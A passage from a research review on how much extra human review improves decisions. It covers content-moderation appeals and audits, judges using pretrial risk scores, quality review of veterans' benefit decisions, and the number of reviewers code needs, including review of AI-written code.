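The Centre ruled for the user in another 7,378 cases because the platform had not supplied the content. Including these default decisions would raise the overturn rate to 88% (9,092 of 10,285), but the Centre could not assess whether the platform had been wrong in those cases. Most defaults concerned suspended accounts, and in the few suspension cases the Centre could examine, it agreed with the platform about two-thirds of the time.

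Even the 59% comes from an unusual set of cases. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech or work on related problems supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about posts left up, and the Centre overturned 68% of the platforms' decisions in those disputes. People who monitor hate speech professionally are likely to choose clear violations, so their cases are good evidence that platforms miss such posts but can't be used to estimate how often.

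Other dispute bodies report similar results. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, describes the record of User Rights, a Berlin body where two of them work. User Rights rejected the platform's decision in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of those that involved a substantive legal review. In cases about restricted content where the platform should have supplied the material, User Rights decided 66% on the basis that information was missing, and it ruled for the complainant in almost all of those.

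Platforms do not have to follow these rulings, so they may leave a decision in place even after it is overturned. Eder and colleagues report that content ended up as User Rights had recommended in almost 90% of TikTok cases and about 13% of Meta cases. These figures include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and fewer than 7% of those against Meta.

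Appeals Centre Europe had a similar experience in cases involving the three campaigning organisations. It sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions in these cases but knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. An outside reviewer may identify many errors, but its review corrects almost no additional errors if the platform ignores its rulings.

Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts, but the Board chooses which cases to take, so its overturn rate would reflect those choices as well as Meta's accuracy. Sometimes the Board's selection of a case prompts Meta to look again and reverse its decision before the Board rules. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* treats these cases as a separate category, called summary decisions.

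The Board may prevent more errors through its recommendations, which can affect many posts at once. The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) lists more than 300 recommendations since January 2021 and reports that Meta has implemented or made progress on 74% of them. This figure measures how far Meta has acted on the advice but doesn't show how many mistakes that prevented.

### How much a 1% appeal rate leaves unknown

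Suppose a platform removes one million posts, users appeal 1% of the removals (10,000), and the platform overturns half of those (5,000). Assume that every appeal decision is correct.

As with the insurance refusals described earlier, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.5%, if the other 990,000 removals were all correct, to 99.5%, if they were all wrong. Neither extreme is likely, but the appeals alone cannot rule out an error rate of 2% or 30%. Some users don't appeal because they know they broke a rule, while others don't know how or don't think it is worth the effort. The appeals process can also discourage people. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the European Commission's provisional view that Meta's system for challenging decisions does not meet the law's requirements.

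A random audit would narrow the range. Suppose the platform picks 1,000 of the million removals at random, whether or not anyone appealed, and finds that 80 were wrong. The estimated error rate is 8%, and the true rate is probably between about 6% and 10%. The platform probably made about 80,000 mistakes, and appeals corrected 5,000 of them, or about 6%.

If the audit had found only ten mistakes, the estimate would have been 10,000 wrongful removals, and appeals would have corrected about half of them. The overturn rate is 50% in both cases, so the platform needs the audit to tell whether appeals correct most of its wrongful removals or hardly any. To estimate how many violating posts it missed, the platform would also need to sample posts that it left up.

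### What audits find, and how far moderators agree

Meta now carries out this kind of audit, in which reviewers look again at samples of the content it has acted on and estimate what share broke the rules (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). The first worldwide results were more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram (Meta, *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, 2025). In the first half of 2026, the share averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so about one removal in eleven or twelve was still a mistake (Meta, *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, 2026).

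These results allow a rough estimate of how many errors appeals correct. If 10% of Facebook's 23.8 million removals in the EU in early 2025 were wrong, about 2.4 million were mistakes. Facebook restored 786,034 posts after complaints, so appeals corrected at most about a third of the mistakes. If 20% were wrong, the upper end of Meta's estimate for December 2024, appeals corrected at most a sixth. The estimate assumes that error rates in the EU were similar to those elsewhere, and the true share is lower if some of the restored posts did break the rules.

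Global Dating Insights reports that TikTok confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions as correct in later checks. This looks better than Meta's result, but it does not show that TikTok is more accurate, because each company judges its own decisions against its own rules and the results also depend on how it selects the decisions to check.

An auditor's own mistakes matter most when errors are rare. Suppose 2% of removals are wrong, and an auditor misjudges 5% of cases. The auditor will correctly identify most of the wrongful removals but will also wrongly label 4.9% of all removals as mistakes. The measured error rate will be 6.8%, more than three times the true rate.

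Meta sometimes has two people label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. In this example, three equally good auditors who make independent mistakes would bring the reported rate down to 2.7%. A few extra reviewers in an audit can help a platform estimate its error rate much more accurately, even though they correct hardly any posts. The improvement will be smaller if the auditors misunderstand a rule in the same way.

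It therefore matters how often moderators disagree about the same post, but Meta does not say how often its labellers need the tiebreaker. The high overturn rates in cross-check cannot be used to estimate this, because the decisions reviewed there were already likely to be wrong. A useful study would have two moderators each do a blinded review of the same random sample of posts.

Indirect evidence suggests that moderators' judgements depend heavily on how they are trained. In late 2025, the estimated share of Instagram views that went to nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and procedures, which affected how people labelled the samples. If Meta is right, these changes raised the measured share by roughly half, with no matching change in what people posted.

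## What does human review add to pretrial risk scores and other official decisions?

Bail decisions are easier to check than content moderation decisions, where two moderators can disagree about a post without either being provably wrong. A released defendant either returns to court and avoids rearrest or does not. But nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so researchers have had to count judges' errors indirectly.

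### What the score predicts and what the judge decides

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually holds a short first hearing to decide whether the person can go home until the case ends, and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a risk score, such as the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history, but not race or gender. It rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a high risk of violent crime. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

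A miss is the release of someone who then skips court or commits a crime. A false alarm is bail or detention for someone who would have done neither. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of those released skip court or commit a crime. The judge has made 120 misses, but the number of false alarms among the other 200 people could be anything from 0 to 200, because no one can observe what they would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also makes a judge hard to compare with a risk score, because the score would have released some of the people the judge detained.

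### A randomised trial in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports early results from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job, home and family. The early results cover 1,891 people, with a year of follow-up.

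The trial therefore measures what seeing a score adds to a judge's decisions, rather than what a judge's review adds to a score. The score added little, as the judge released 705 of 943 people on a signature bond (a promise to return that requires no payment) without seeing it and 705 of 948 after seeing it. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Group | Released on a signature bond, judge without score | Released on a signature bond, judge with score |
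|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Women | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Men | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| White | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| Non-white | 72.7% | 73.7% |

The gap between men and women grew from about 5 to 12 percentage points, although the score ignores gender. Imai and colleagues describe this result as only suggestive because the trial included only 400 women. They found no substantial effect on racial differences. None of these figures measures accuracy, because a judge can become more lenient towards women without becoming better at predicting who will return to court.

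### The judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) measures accuracy using a slightly updated version of the same data. A decision counts as right if it matches what the person would have done on a signature bond. The method avoids the selective labels problem by comparing the two groups instead of calculating either group's error rate.

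Let m be the share of people whom the judge releases and who then commit a crime, b the share who must pay bail, and q the share who would commit a crime if everyone went free. Misses are m. The people on bail who would have committed a crime are q − m, so false alarms are b − (q − m). Adding the two gives a total error rate of

2m + b − q

Nobody knows q, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups apart from chance, so subtracting one group's error rate from the other's cancels it out. The difference depends only on m and b, both of which the court records.

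Applying this formula to the counts in the earlier paper gives an error rate that was 1.7 percentage points lower with the score for new crimes, 0.8 points higher for missed court dates, and 2.0 points higher for violent crimes. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, found no significant change in errors of any kind. These interim data cover about 40% of the cases in the trial, so a small benefit or harm could still emerge.

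The score did influence the judge, but in both directions:

| Judge's decision compared with the PSA's recommendation | Judge without score | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |
| More lenient | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Harsher | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

The most important comparison for human review is between the judge and the score alone. No court let the score decide, but the researchers knew what it would have recommended in each case. The main gap in the data is what people would have done if the score had released them when the judge made them pay bail, as with the 89 people in the second column. Ben-Michael and colleagues considered the best and worst that these people might have done, and calculated a range for how much the score's errors would differ from the judge's.

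Even at the favourable end of that range, the score alone would have produced more false alarms than the judge. Its misses did not differ significantly from the judge's. For violent crime, the judge made better decisions overall if an unnecessary bail order does at least 0.35 times as much harm as a miss. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63 times. Below those thresholds, it was unclear from the data which was better, and the score was not shown to be better at any value. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model made by Meta, and its decisions were also harsher and less accurate than the judge's.

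In Dane County, a first human reviewer appears to reduce false alarms without a clear increase in misses. Part of that advantage may come from the judge being more lenient than the PSA's recommendations. The PSA recommended bail for about 36% of people, and the judge required it for about 25%. Raising the score's threshold for bail would also have produced fewer false alarms, although it might have missed more crimes.

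### Judges who override the recommendation

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured accuracy separately from leniency, using 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. All the judges saw a risk score and a recommendation. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

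To evaluate these overrides fairly, the researchers compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the result with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores. The judge does better than the algorithm only if fewer of the people the judge releases miss court or are arrested again.

The comparison still requires an estimate of how the detained people would have behaved. Judges got cases almost at random because of their shift patterns, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so their records show roughly how low-scoring defendants as a whole behave when free. For other groups, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against misconduct among the people that judge released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

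The misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. Angelova and colleagues calculate that following the algorithm would have prevented about 300 incidents of misconduct a year without detaining more people.

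The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimate that if the judges had released everyone, the rate would have been 14.7%. For every 1,000 defendants, that means about 132 incidents under the judges' decisions and 147 if everyone had been released. The 170 people the judges detained would therefore have added about 15 incidents, a rate of 9%, compared with 15.9% among those released. Given the margin of error, the two groups may have been equally risky, but even then the judges' choices would have been no better than chance.

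These results depend on extending the lines correctly. If the researchers had ignored the near-random assignment and assumed the best or worst about every detained person, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. A more cautious version of their method, which stops at the most lenient judge for each group, still gives a share of at least 87%. The result also holds separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent crimes, so the reason is probably not that some judges care more about serious crimes.

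### The judges who did better

The other 10% of judges, about six people, made better decisions than the algorithm, though the true share could be anywhere from close to zero to about one in five. Skill seems to persist, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after the researchers allowed for chance.

The better judges seem to have differed from their colleagues in how they used information outside the risk score. They did not override the algorithm less often or at different scores, and they weighed the facts in the score in much the same way. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became stricter with low-risk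 defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. This fits the pattern in the lending studies described earlier, in which extra information helped some reviewers and misled others.

Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same likelihood of misconduct. About a third of judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm, and more accurate judges were more likely to be in this group.

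The judge in Dane County did better than the score, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse. Both results can be right, because Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the score at its own, harsher threshold, while Angelova and colleagues adjusted the threshold to match each judge. The people and the information also differed. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. A court would have to measure its own judges to know whether they improve on its score.

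### When scores change leniency

A risk score can change how often judges release defendants without making their decisions more accurate. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider such a score. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases from before and after the law. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes also rose. After allowing for different regional trends, Stevenson found that the scores had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

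Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the risk score. Bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the consequences of a mistake for a judge, who can partly blame the algorithm if a release goes wrong.

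Elections provide some evidence that judges override risk scores partly to protect themselves. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct changed little. If judges do override scores for this reason, their overrides will be a poor guide to where the scores are wrong.

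Following the score more often may still reduce detention with little harm to public safety. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that judges who usually followed recommendations to release freed more than three times as many people as judges who rarely did. Yet the people assigned to the two groups of judges reoffended at the same rate, and racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed the recommendations more often.

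From the wider literature, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude in *Man and Machine* that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Nearly all of this research concerns decisions that each involve one judge and one score. It can help a court decide whether a judge should have the final say over an algorithm, but it does not measure what a second official would add.

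### Supervisors and second judges

Some systems have a second official. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, a pretrial officer could recommend overriding the algorithm, but only with a supervisor's approval. Officers did so in about 8% of cases, or roughly 3,000 times, nearly always to recommend detention. The judge then made the final decision. The study measures the accuracy of the judges, not of the officers or their supervisors.

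Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, similarly uses a tool to score calls about possible abuse or neglect, and staff need a supervisor's approval to drop a call with a very high score. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required approval. This is good evidence that the first human reviewer noticed some of the tool's errors, but it doesn't show whether supervisors improved the decisions further.

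US immigration officers also use a risk tool when deciding whether to detain someone, and a supervisor reviews their decision. In 2018 Reuters reported that the government had changed the tool so that it no longer recommended release. After that, officers had to override the tool to release someone, but not to detain them. Requiring extra approval only for overrides can therefore push decisions in one direction, however skilled the supervisor is.

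Supervisors can improve accuracy only if they can tell good overrides from bad ones. Suppose staff propose 100 overrides, of which 40 would correct an error and 60 would create one. Without review, the result is a net loss of 20 correct decisions. A supervisor who approves 80% of the good overrides and half of the bad ones lets through 32 corrections and 30 new errors, a net gain of two. A supervisor who approves 95% of both lets through 38 corrections and 57 new errors, a net loss of 19. An agency could check whether its supervisors improve accuracy by letting a random sample of overrides take effect without approval and comparing the results.

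Bail review by another judge is a more independent check. In federal cases, a defendant can ask a higher judge to review a magistrate's detention order, and prosecutors can challenge a release. But this review has the same problem of unobserved outcomes, because the court will learn whether the second judge made a mistake only if that judge releases the defendant. As with other appeals, the cases that reach a second judge are also not a random sample.

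### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The best evidence on adding a second official comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which used no AI in these reviews. The Board hears cases from veterans who dispute decisions about their benefits, usually disability benefits. Veterans who disagree with the Board's decision can appeal to a federal court, which may send the case back for another decision.

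For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly selected some of its judges' draft decisions for an extra review by a team of full-time lawyers. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before issuing the decision. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) treated this as a natural experiment. It used data on nearly 600,000 cases to compare the 5–10% of drafts that were reviewed with those that were not.

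The check had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court reversed the Board. With so many cases, a large benefit would have been easy to see. By these measures, adding experienced lawyers to the process reduced errors by almost nothing.

One possible explanation is that the judges' drafts contained few errors to find, but appeal results cast doubt on it. The Board reported that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate. However, *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that when veterans appealed decisions the reviewers had passed as error-free, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. That is not an error rate for all the approved decisions, but it shows that the reviewers passed many that the court would not accept.

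Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the failure was "likely by design". The review meant to correct errors also produced the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress. A stricter standard would have corrected more decisions but made the Board look worse. According to SIEPR, the Board used a very deferential definition of an error, which kept the published rate high. David Ames, a co-author of the study, had run the review office and had come to doubt that its work helped veterans.

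The experiment compares checked drafts with unchecked ones, but judges knew that the reviewers might select any draft. If this made judges more careful with every case, the comparison would miss that improvement. The court still returned cases at a high rate, which suggests that any such effect was too small to solve the problem. Appeals also leave out wrongly granted benefits, so the study provides little evidence about whether the reviewers prevented those errors.

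The Board still checks a random sample of drafts for errors, using its own definition of an error. *VA Disability Benefits*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found shortfalls in how the Board calculates its accuracy rate. It also found that the Board had not fully investigated the causes of common errors. Doing so might lead to better ways of preventing them.

Veterans can also return with new evidence in a supplemental claim. *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, by CCK Law, a firm that represents veterans, reports that these claims rose from 50,102 in the 2019 financial year to 685,669 in 2025, and that about half lead to at least some of the benefits the veteran wants. Lawyers generally cannot take part until after the first decision, so the original file may be missing evidence, and a second official reading the same file would not find it either.

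### What error counts leave out

Defenders of human review can reply that courts and benefit agencies owe people not only an accurate result but also an explanation, a chance to respond and someone who is answerable for the decision. A PSA score doesn't include a defendant's job or family, for example, but a judge can listen to what the defendant says about them. Even if the judge then decides in line with the score, the defendant has had a hearing. Imai and colleagues give human agency and accountability as reasons why people still make such decisions even though algorithms might be more accurate.

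The law recognises some of these interests. *Judging Risk*, a law review article, describes a federal appeals court ruling that the cash-bail system in Harris County, Texas, violated the constitutional right to due process. The article says the procedures were so flawed that judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice. Judges there had departed from recommendations to release people as much as 66% of the time. The objection concerned the procedure as well as the number of wrong decisions. A fair procedure might have led to some of the same detentions, but it would have given each defendant a proper chance to contest the decision.

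*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes a disagreement over whether risk scores make pretrial decisions more legitimate. Supporters expect them to, because the scores apply a consistent, statistical method. Critics argue that the scores reinforce existing inequalities and so make the decisions less legitimate. Judges who can question a score may address some of the critics' concerns, but they will make those concerns worse if their overrides increase racial disparities.

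This reply is a stronger argument for a first human reviewer than for a second, and its strength also depends on what the reviewer does. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided before the hearing and asked the defendant no questions, so a human made the decision but the defendant had little chance to be heard. The Board's quality reviewers read drafts and wrote to judges, which gave veterans no new chance to speak. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion to the study of the Board, describes quality assurance as the leading academic response to the limits of individual hearings. Quality assurance is supposed to make up for hearings' inability to prevent errors on their own. The person affected never sees this kind of check, so it has to be judged mainly by the errors it corrects.

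Extra review can also make a process less fair by making it slower. SIEPR reports that disputed veterans' claims took an average of seven years to resolve. In one quarter of 2016, about 7% of the cases the benefits agency counted as resolved had ended because the veteran died.

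## How many reviewers does code need?

In code review, at least one colleague reads a programmer's proposed change before it becomes part of the shared program. The reviewer may ask questions, request corrections or approve the change. If the reviewer misses a problem, the company often finds out eventually, because the program fails and somebody has to fix it. Any reviewer who finds a serious problem can usually block the change, so adding reviewers should reduce misses.

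Counting reviewers' comments would exaggerate how many errors they catch. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) found that only 18% of the issues that review teams recorded were true defects, meaning faults that would make the program work incorrectly. Another 60% concerned readability or coding conventions, and 22% led to no change. Testing may catch defects that reviewers miss, so only some missed defects reach users.

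### A randomised experiment at Lucent

Porter and colleagues ran their experiment on a live project at Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing a compiler (software that translates code into a form machines can run) for a telephone switching system. The experiment involved no AI, so it measures what a second, third and fourth human reviewer add to the first. Over 18 months from June 1994, the developers carried out 88 inspections, which are formal code reviews. Lucent normally used four reviewers for each.

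For each piece of code, about 300 lines on average, the researchers randomly chose one, two or four reviewers from a pool of 11 experienced developers. They also randomly chose whether one team or two separate teams would inspect it. With two teams, the code's author sometimes had to fix the defects the first team found before the second team began. The reviewers in each team read the code alone, then met the author to agree on a list of defects.

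| Reviewers per team | One team | Two teams, no repairs in between | Two teams, repairs in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7 inspections | 18 | 5 |
| Two | 26 | 15 | 4 |
| Four | 13 | Not tested | Not tested |

Overall, neither team size nor the number of teams significantly affected how many defects the reviewers found. In direct comparisons, however, a single reviewer did worse than two or four, while two and four did equally well. The researchers stopped using single reviewers in early 1995, after seven inspections, because they worried that such a weak check would harm the product.

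These results can both be right, since a test of all the arrangements together may miss a difference between two of them. However, the direct comparisons had a one-in-ten risk of mistaking chance for a real difference, so seven inspections are only modest evidence against using a single reviewer. Timing probably doesn't explain the single reviewers' poor result. Inspections found a median of 18 defects per 1,000 lines in the first months of the project, compared with 10 later. The single reviewers worked only in the earlier part of the experiment, so they probably had more defects to find.

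Two people who inspected the code in separate one-person teams also found more defects than one person did, and about as many as two people in the same team. Adding a second two-person team to the first made no detectable difference. It therefore seems that a second reviewer helped, whether or not the two worked as a team, but that a third and fourth did not. However, both comparisons with a single reviewer rely on the same seven inspections.

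Total effort rose significantly with the number of reviewers. The median across all arrangements was 22 person-hours per 1,000 lines, including the author's time. Larger teams did not take longer to arrange. But when two teams of two reviewed the code in turn, with repairs in between, they took a median of 20 working days to finish their meetings, compared with about 10 for the other arrangements.

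Porter and colleagues suggest that cutting the usual team from four reviewers to two could save a lot of effort without missing more defects. A typical release of the switching software needed about 1,500 inspections. If each reviewer prepared for two hours, Lucent's usual limit, removing two reviewers from every inspection would save 6,000 hours of reading per release, plus meeting time.

### Why four reviewers found no more than two

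Before the meeting, reviewers on the same team often found entirely different defects. The median overlap was zero in both two-person and four-person teams. This makes it surprising that four reviewers did no better than two, because adding reviewers who find different defects should increase the total found.

The overlap also suggests that the Lucent reviewers probably each found a fairly small share of the defects. If two independent reviewers each caught 70% of the defects, both would have found 54% of those on their combined list, compared with about 5% if each caught only 10%. At a 10% catch rate, two independent reviewers would together find 19% of the defects and four would find 34%, almost twice as many.

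Some of the missing overlap may be due to chance. Inspections typically found only three or four true defects in a piece of code, so two reviewers could easily have none in common. Chance is a weaker explanation for the four-person teams, because any of six pairs of reviewers could have overlapped.

Reviewers in four-person teams each found about as many defects as those in two-person teams, so there was no sign that they put in less effort. The extra findings may instead have been rejected at the meeting. Four-person teams rejected a larger share of the issues their members brought, and discussion did not lead them to more new defects than two-person teams found that way. Porter and colleagues suspect that some of the rejected issues were real. If so, the meetings had the same weakness as arbitration in the London breast-screening study, where radiologists dismissed many cancers that the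 AI had flagged.

The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest advantage for four reviewers. The researchers did not know how many defects each piece of code contained, so they compared the number found per 1,000 lines, as if all the code were equally faulty. They were still setting up a way to track defects that emerged in testing and use, so the experiment measured how many defects reviewers found but not how many reached users.

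### Reviewer numbers in everyday projects

Much larger datasets come from ordinary projects, where developers choose how many reviewers to involve. Researchers identify missed bugs by tracing the lines repaired in a later fix back to the change that last altered them. This method sometimes identifies the wrong change, and it can only find bugs that somebody eventually fixed.

Bavota and Russo used it in *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two* on 87,197 changes to the LibreOffice office suite, the scientific computing program Scilab and part of the Android operating system. The table shows the percentage of changes that led to a later bug fix.

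| Project | Unreviewed changes | Reviewed changes | Average reviewers, changes without a later fix | Average reviewers, changes with a later fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 17% | 5% | 4.15 | 4.28 |
| LibreOffice | 6% | 3% | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| Scilab | 13% | 5% | 1.22 | 1.06 |

In all three projects, unreviewed changes were at least twice as likely as reviewed ones to lead to a bug fix. Large changes are more likely to contain bugs, but in LibreOffice and Scilab the reviewed changes were larger, so size does not explain the result there. This comparison is mostly between having a human reviewer and having none, and it did not involve AI.

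The last two columns show that in LibreOffice and Scilab, where most changes had one reviewer, the changes that led to bugs had slightly fewer reviewers on average. In Android, where changes had about four reviewers on average, there was no significant difference. This fits the Lucent result, in which a second reviewer helped but later ones did not.

But the second reviewer probably doesn't account for the whole difference in the LibreOffice figures. If no change had more than two reviewers, the averages imply that about 3.5% of changes with one reviewer led to a bug fix, compared with 0.8% of those with two. (A few did have more, but allowing for them makes little difference.) The second reviewer would then have stopped about three-quarters of the bugs that got past the first, while the first had stopped less than 40%. An equally good second reviewer should not catch a larger share than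 the first, so something else probably differed between the two groups of changes. Perhaps the most careful programmers were also the most likely to ask for a second review.

Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues found in *Investigating Code Review Quality* that 54% of 28,127 reviews at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had approved a change that later needed a fix. This is not comparable with the 3% to 5% in the table, because Bavota and Russo counted only bugs. Mozilla's records did not separate bugs from requests for new features, so Kononenko and colleagues counted both.

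Mozilla reviews were less likely to miss a bug when more developers had joined the discussion, but generally more likely to miss one when more people were on the list to receive updates. People on that list may not have read the code, so this is not good evidence that extra reviewers do harm. Reviewers with a long queue of other requests also missed more bugs.

Mozilla's closest equivalent to adding a reviewer was a "super review", in which one of about 30 senior developers had to approve changes to core parts of the software, in addition to the usual review. After adjusting for the size of the change and other factors, a super review was associated with a 12 to 14 percentage point lower chance of a missed bug across Mozilla, but with no significant difference in the Firefox module. Super reviewers were highly experienced, so the benefit may have come more from their expertise than from having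 an extra reviewer. The statistical models also explained less than a fifth of the variation in which reviews missed bugs.

In *A Study of the Quality-Impacting Practices of Modern Code Review*, Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues looked at defects that appeared after Sony Mobile released its phone software. Neither the share of changes that colleagues had reviewed nor the length of the online discussion predicted these defects. Developers there often discussed code in person, so the records may have missed much of the reviewing. But parts of the software with more changes tested only by their author tended to have more of these defects, which suggests that a check by someone else was useful.

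### When risky changes get more reviewers

Developers often ask more people to review changes they consider risky, which can make extra reviewers appear harmful. Suppose 10% of routine changes contain a bug and one reviewer catches half of these, so 5% still have a bug after review. Among risky changes, 40% contain a bug and two reviewers catch three-quarters of these, which leaves 10%. Changes with two reviewers are then twice as likely to have a bug after review as changes with one, even though a single reviewer would have left bugs in 20% of the risky changes.

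Researchers can adjust for the size of a change, but developers may notice risks that the records don't measure. At Microsoft, for example, authors and reviewers have invited more people after a first round of review because a change seemed risky. The bias can also run in the opposite direction, as it may have in LibreOffice, so these studies cannot give a reliable figure for the effect of a second reviewer.

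Despite this uncertainty, many large projects have settled on about two. Around 2010, the median number of people who reviewed a change was two at the chipmaker AMD, on Microsoft's Bing, Office and SQL Server, and on Google's Android and Chrome OS projects. (The higher Android average in the table may include people on the reviewer list who never took part.) At Microsoft, authors typically invited three or four people, but only two took part. Some of those invited may have left the job to the others, a problem Meta has tried to solve by assigning a named reviewer.

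At Microsoft, reviews with more active participants had only slightly more comments, and developers did not submit more revisions. This is consistent with small gains beyond two reviewers, although comments are a poor measure of defects. The shared preference for two may also reflect reviewers' limited time, so it does not prove that two is the best number.

A second reviewer can also be worth having for reasons other than catching errors. On the three Microsoft products, reviewing at least doubled the number of files a typical developer had worked with or read, which makes it easier for a team to cope when someone leaves.

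### How many people does it take to find a security flaw?

Two reviewers may be too few to catch security flaws. Researchers hired 30 developers to check a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some reviewers may have seemed better at finding flaws partly because they were more willing to flag anything suspicious.

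The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on how hard a flaw is to see. If each independent reviewer has a one-in-three chance of noticing it, a team needs eight people for a 95% chance that at least one will. If the chance is one in ten, the team needs 29. These numbers are too low if reviewers tend to overlook the same flaws.

Reviewers could easily share such a blind spot, because many are not looking for security problems. *A security perspective on code review* (Di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) found that only about 1% of reviewers' comments addressed security in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. An online experiment tested 146 people, most of them software developers, on spotting flaws in how a program checks its input. They did much better when the code made a possible attack visible. Prompting them to look for the flaw helped, but many still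 missed it when no attack was visible.

A second reviewer with security training, or with instructions to look for a particular kind of attack, may therefore catch more than another general reviewer. Porter and colleagues similarly expected better techniques for finding ordinary defects to help more than changing the size or number of review teams at Lucent, where reviewers had no checklists or special roles.

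### Human review of AI-written code

A colleague who reviews AI-written code is the second human to check it if the programmer read it carefully before proposing it, but the first if the programmer submitted it unread. Company records usually do not distinguish between these cases, so it is hard to tell whether a study is measuring the effect of adding a first reviewer or a second.

Recent evidence mostly concerns how much human review takes place. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed changes per engineer. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of its proposed changes as AI-written. The total number of changes had roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by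 half.

| Share of proposed changes with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all changes without comment, both before and after. They may have read those changes carefully, but approval alone doesn't show that they did.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise as human review became less common. The missing human reviews may have been unlikely to catch many serious errors, or the AI reviewers may have caught those errors instead. He and colleagues warn that reversals are a coarse measure that leaves out many defects, service failures and maintenance problems. The result is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it can't show what a human reviewer adds.

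The company merged AI-written and other changes at about the same rate. The AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to completion, after the researchers adjusted for the author, the month and the size of the change. They also received about 9% more human comments. A change may spend most of its review time waiting, so the delay doesn't measure labour.

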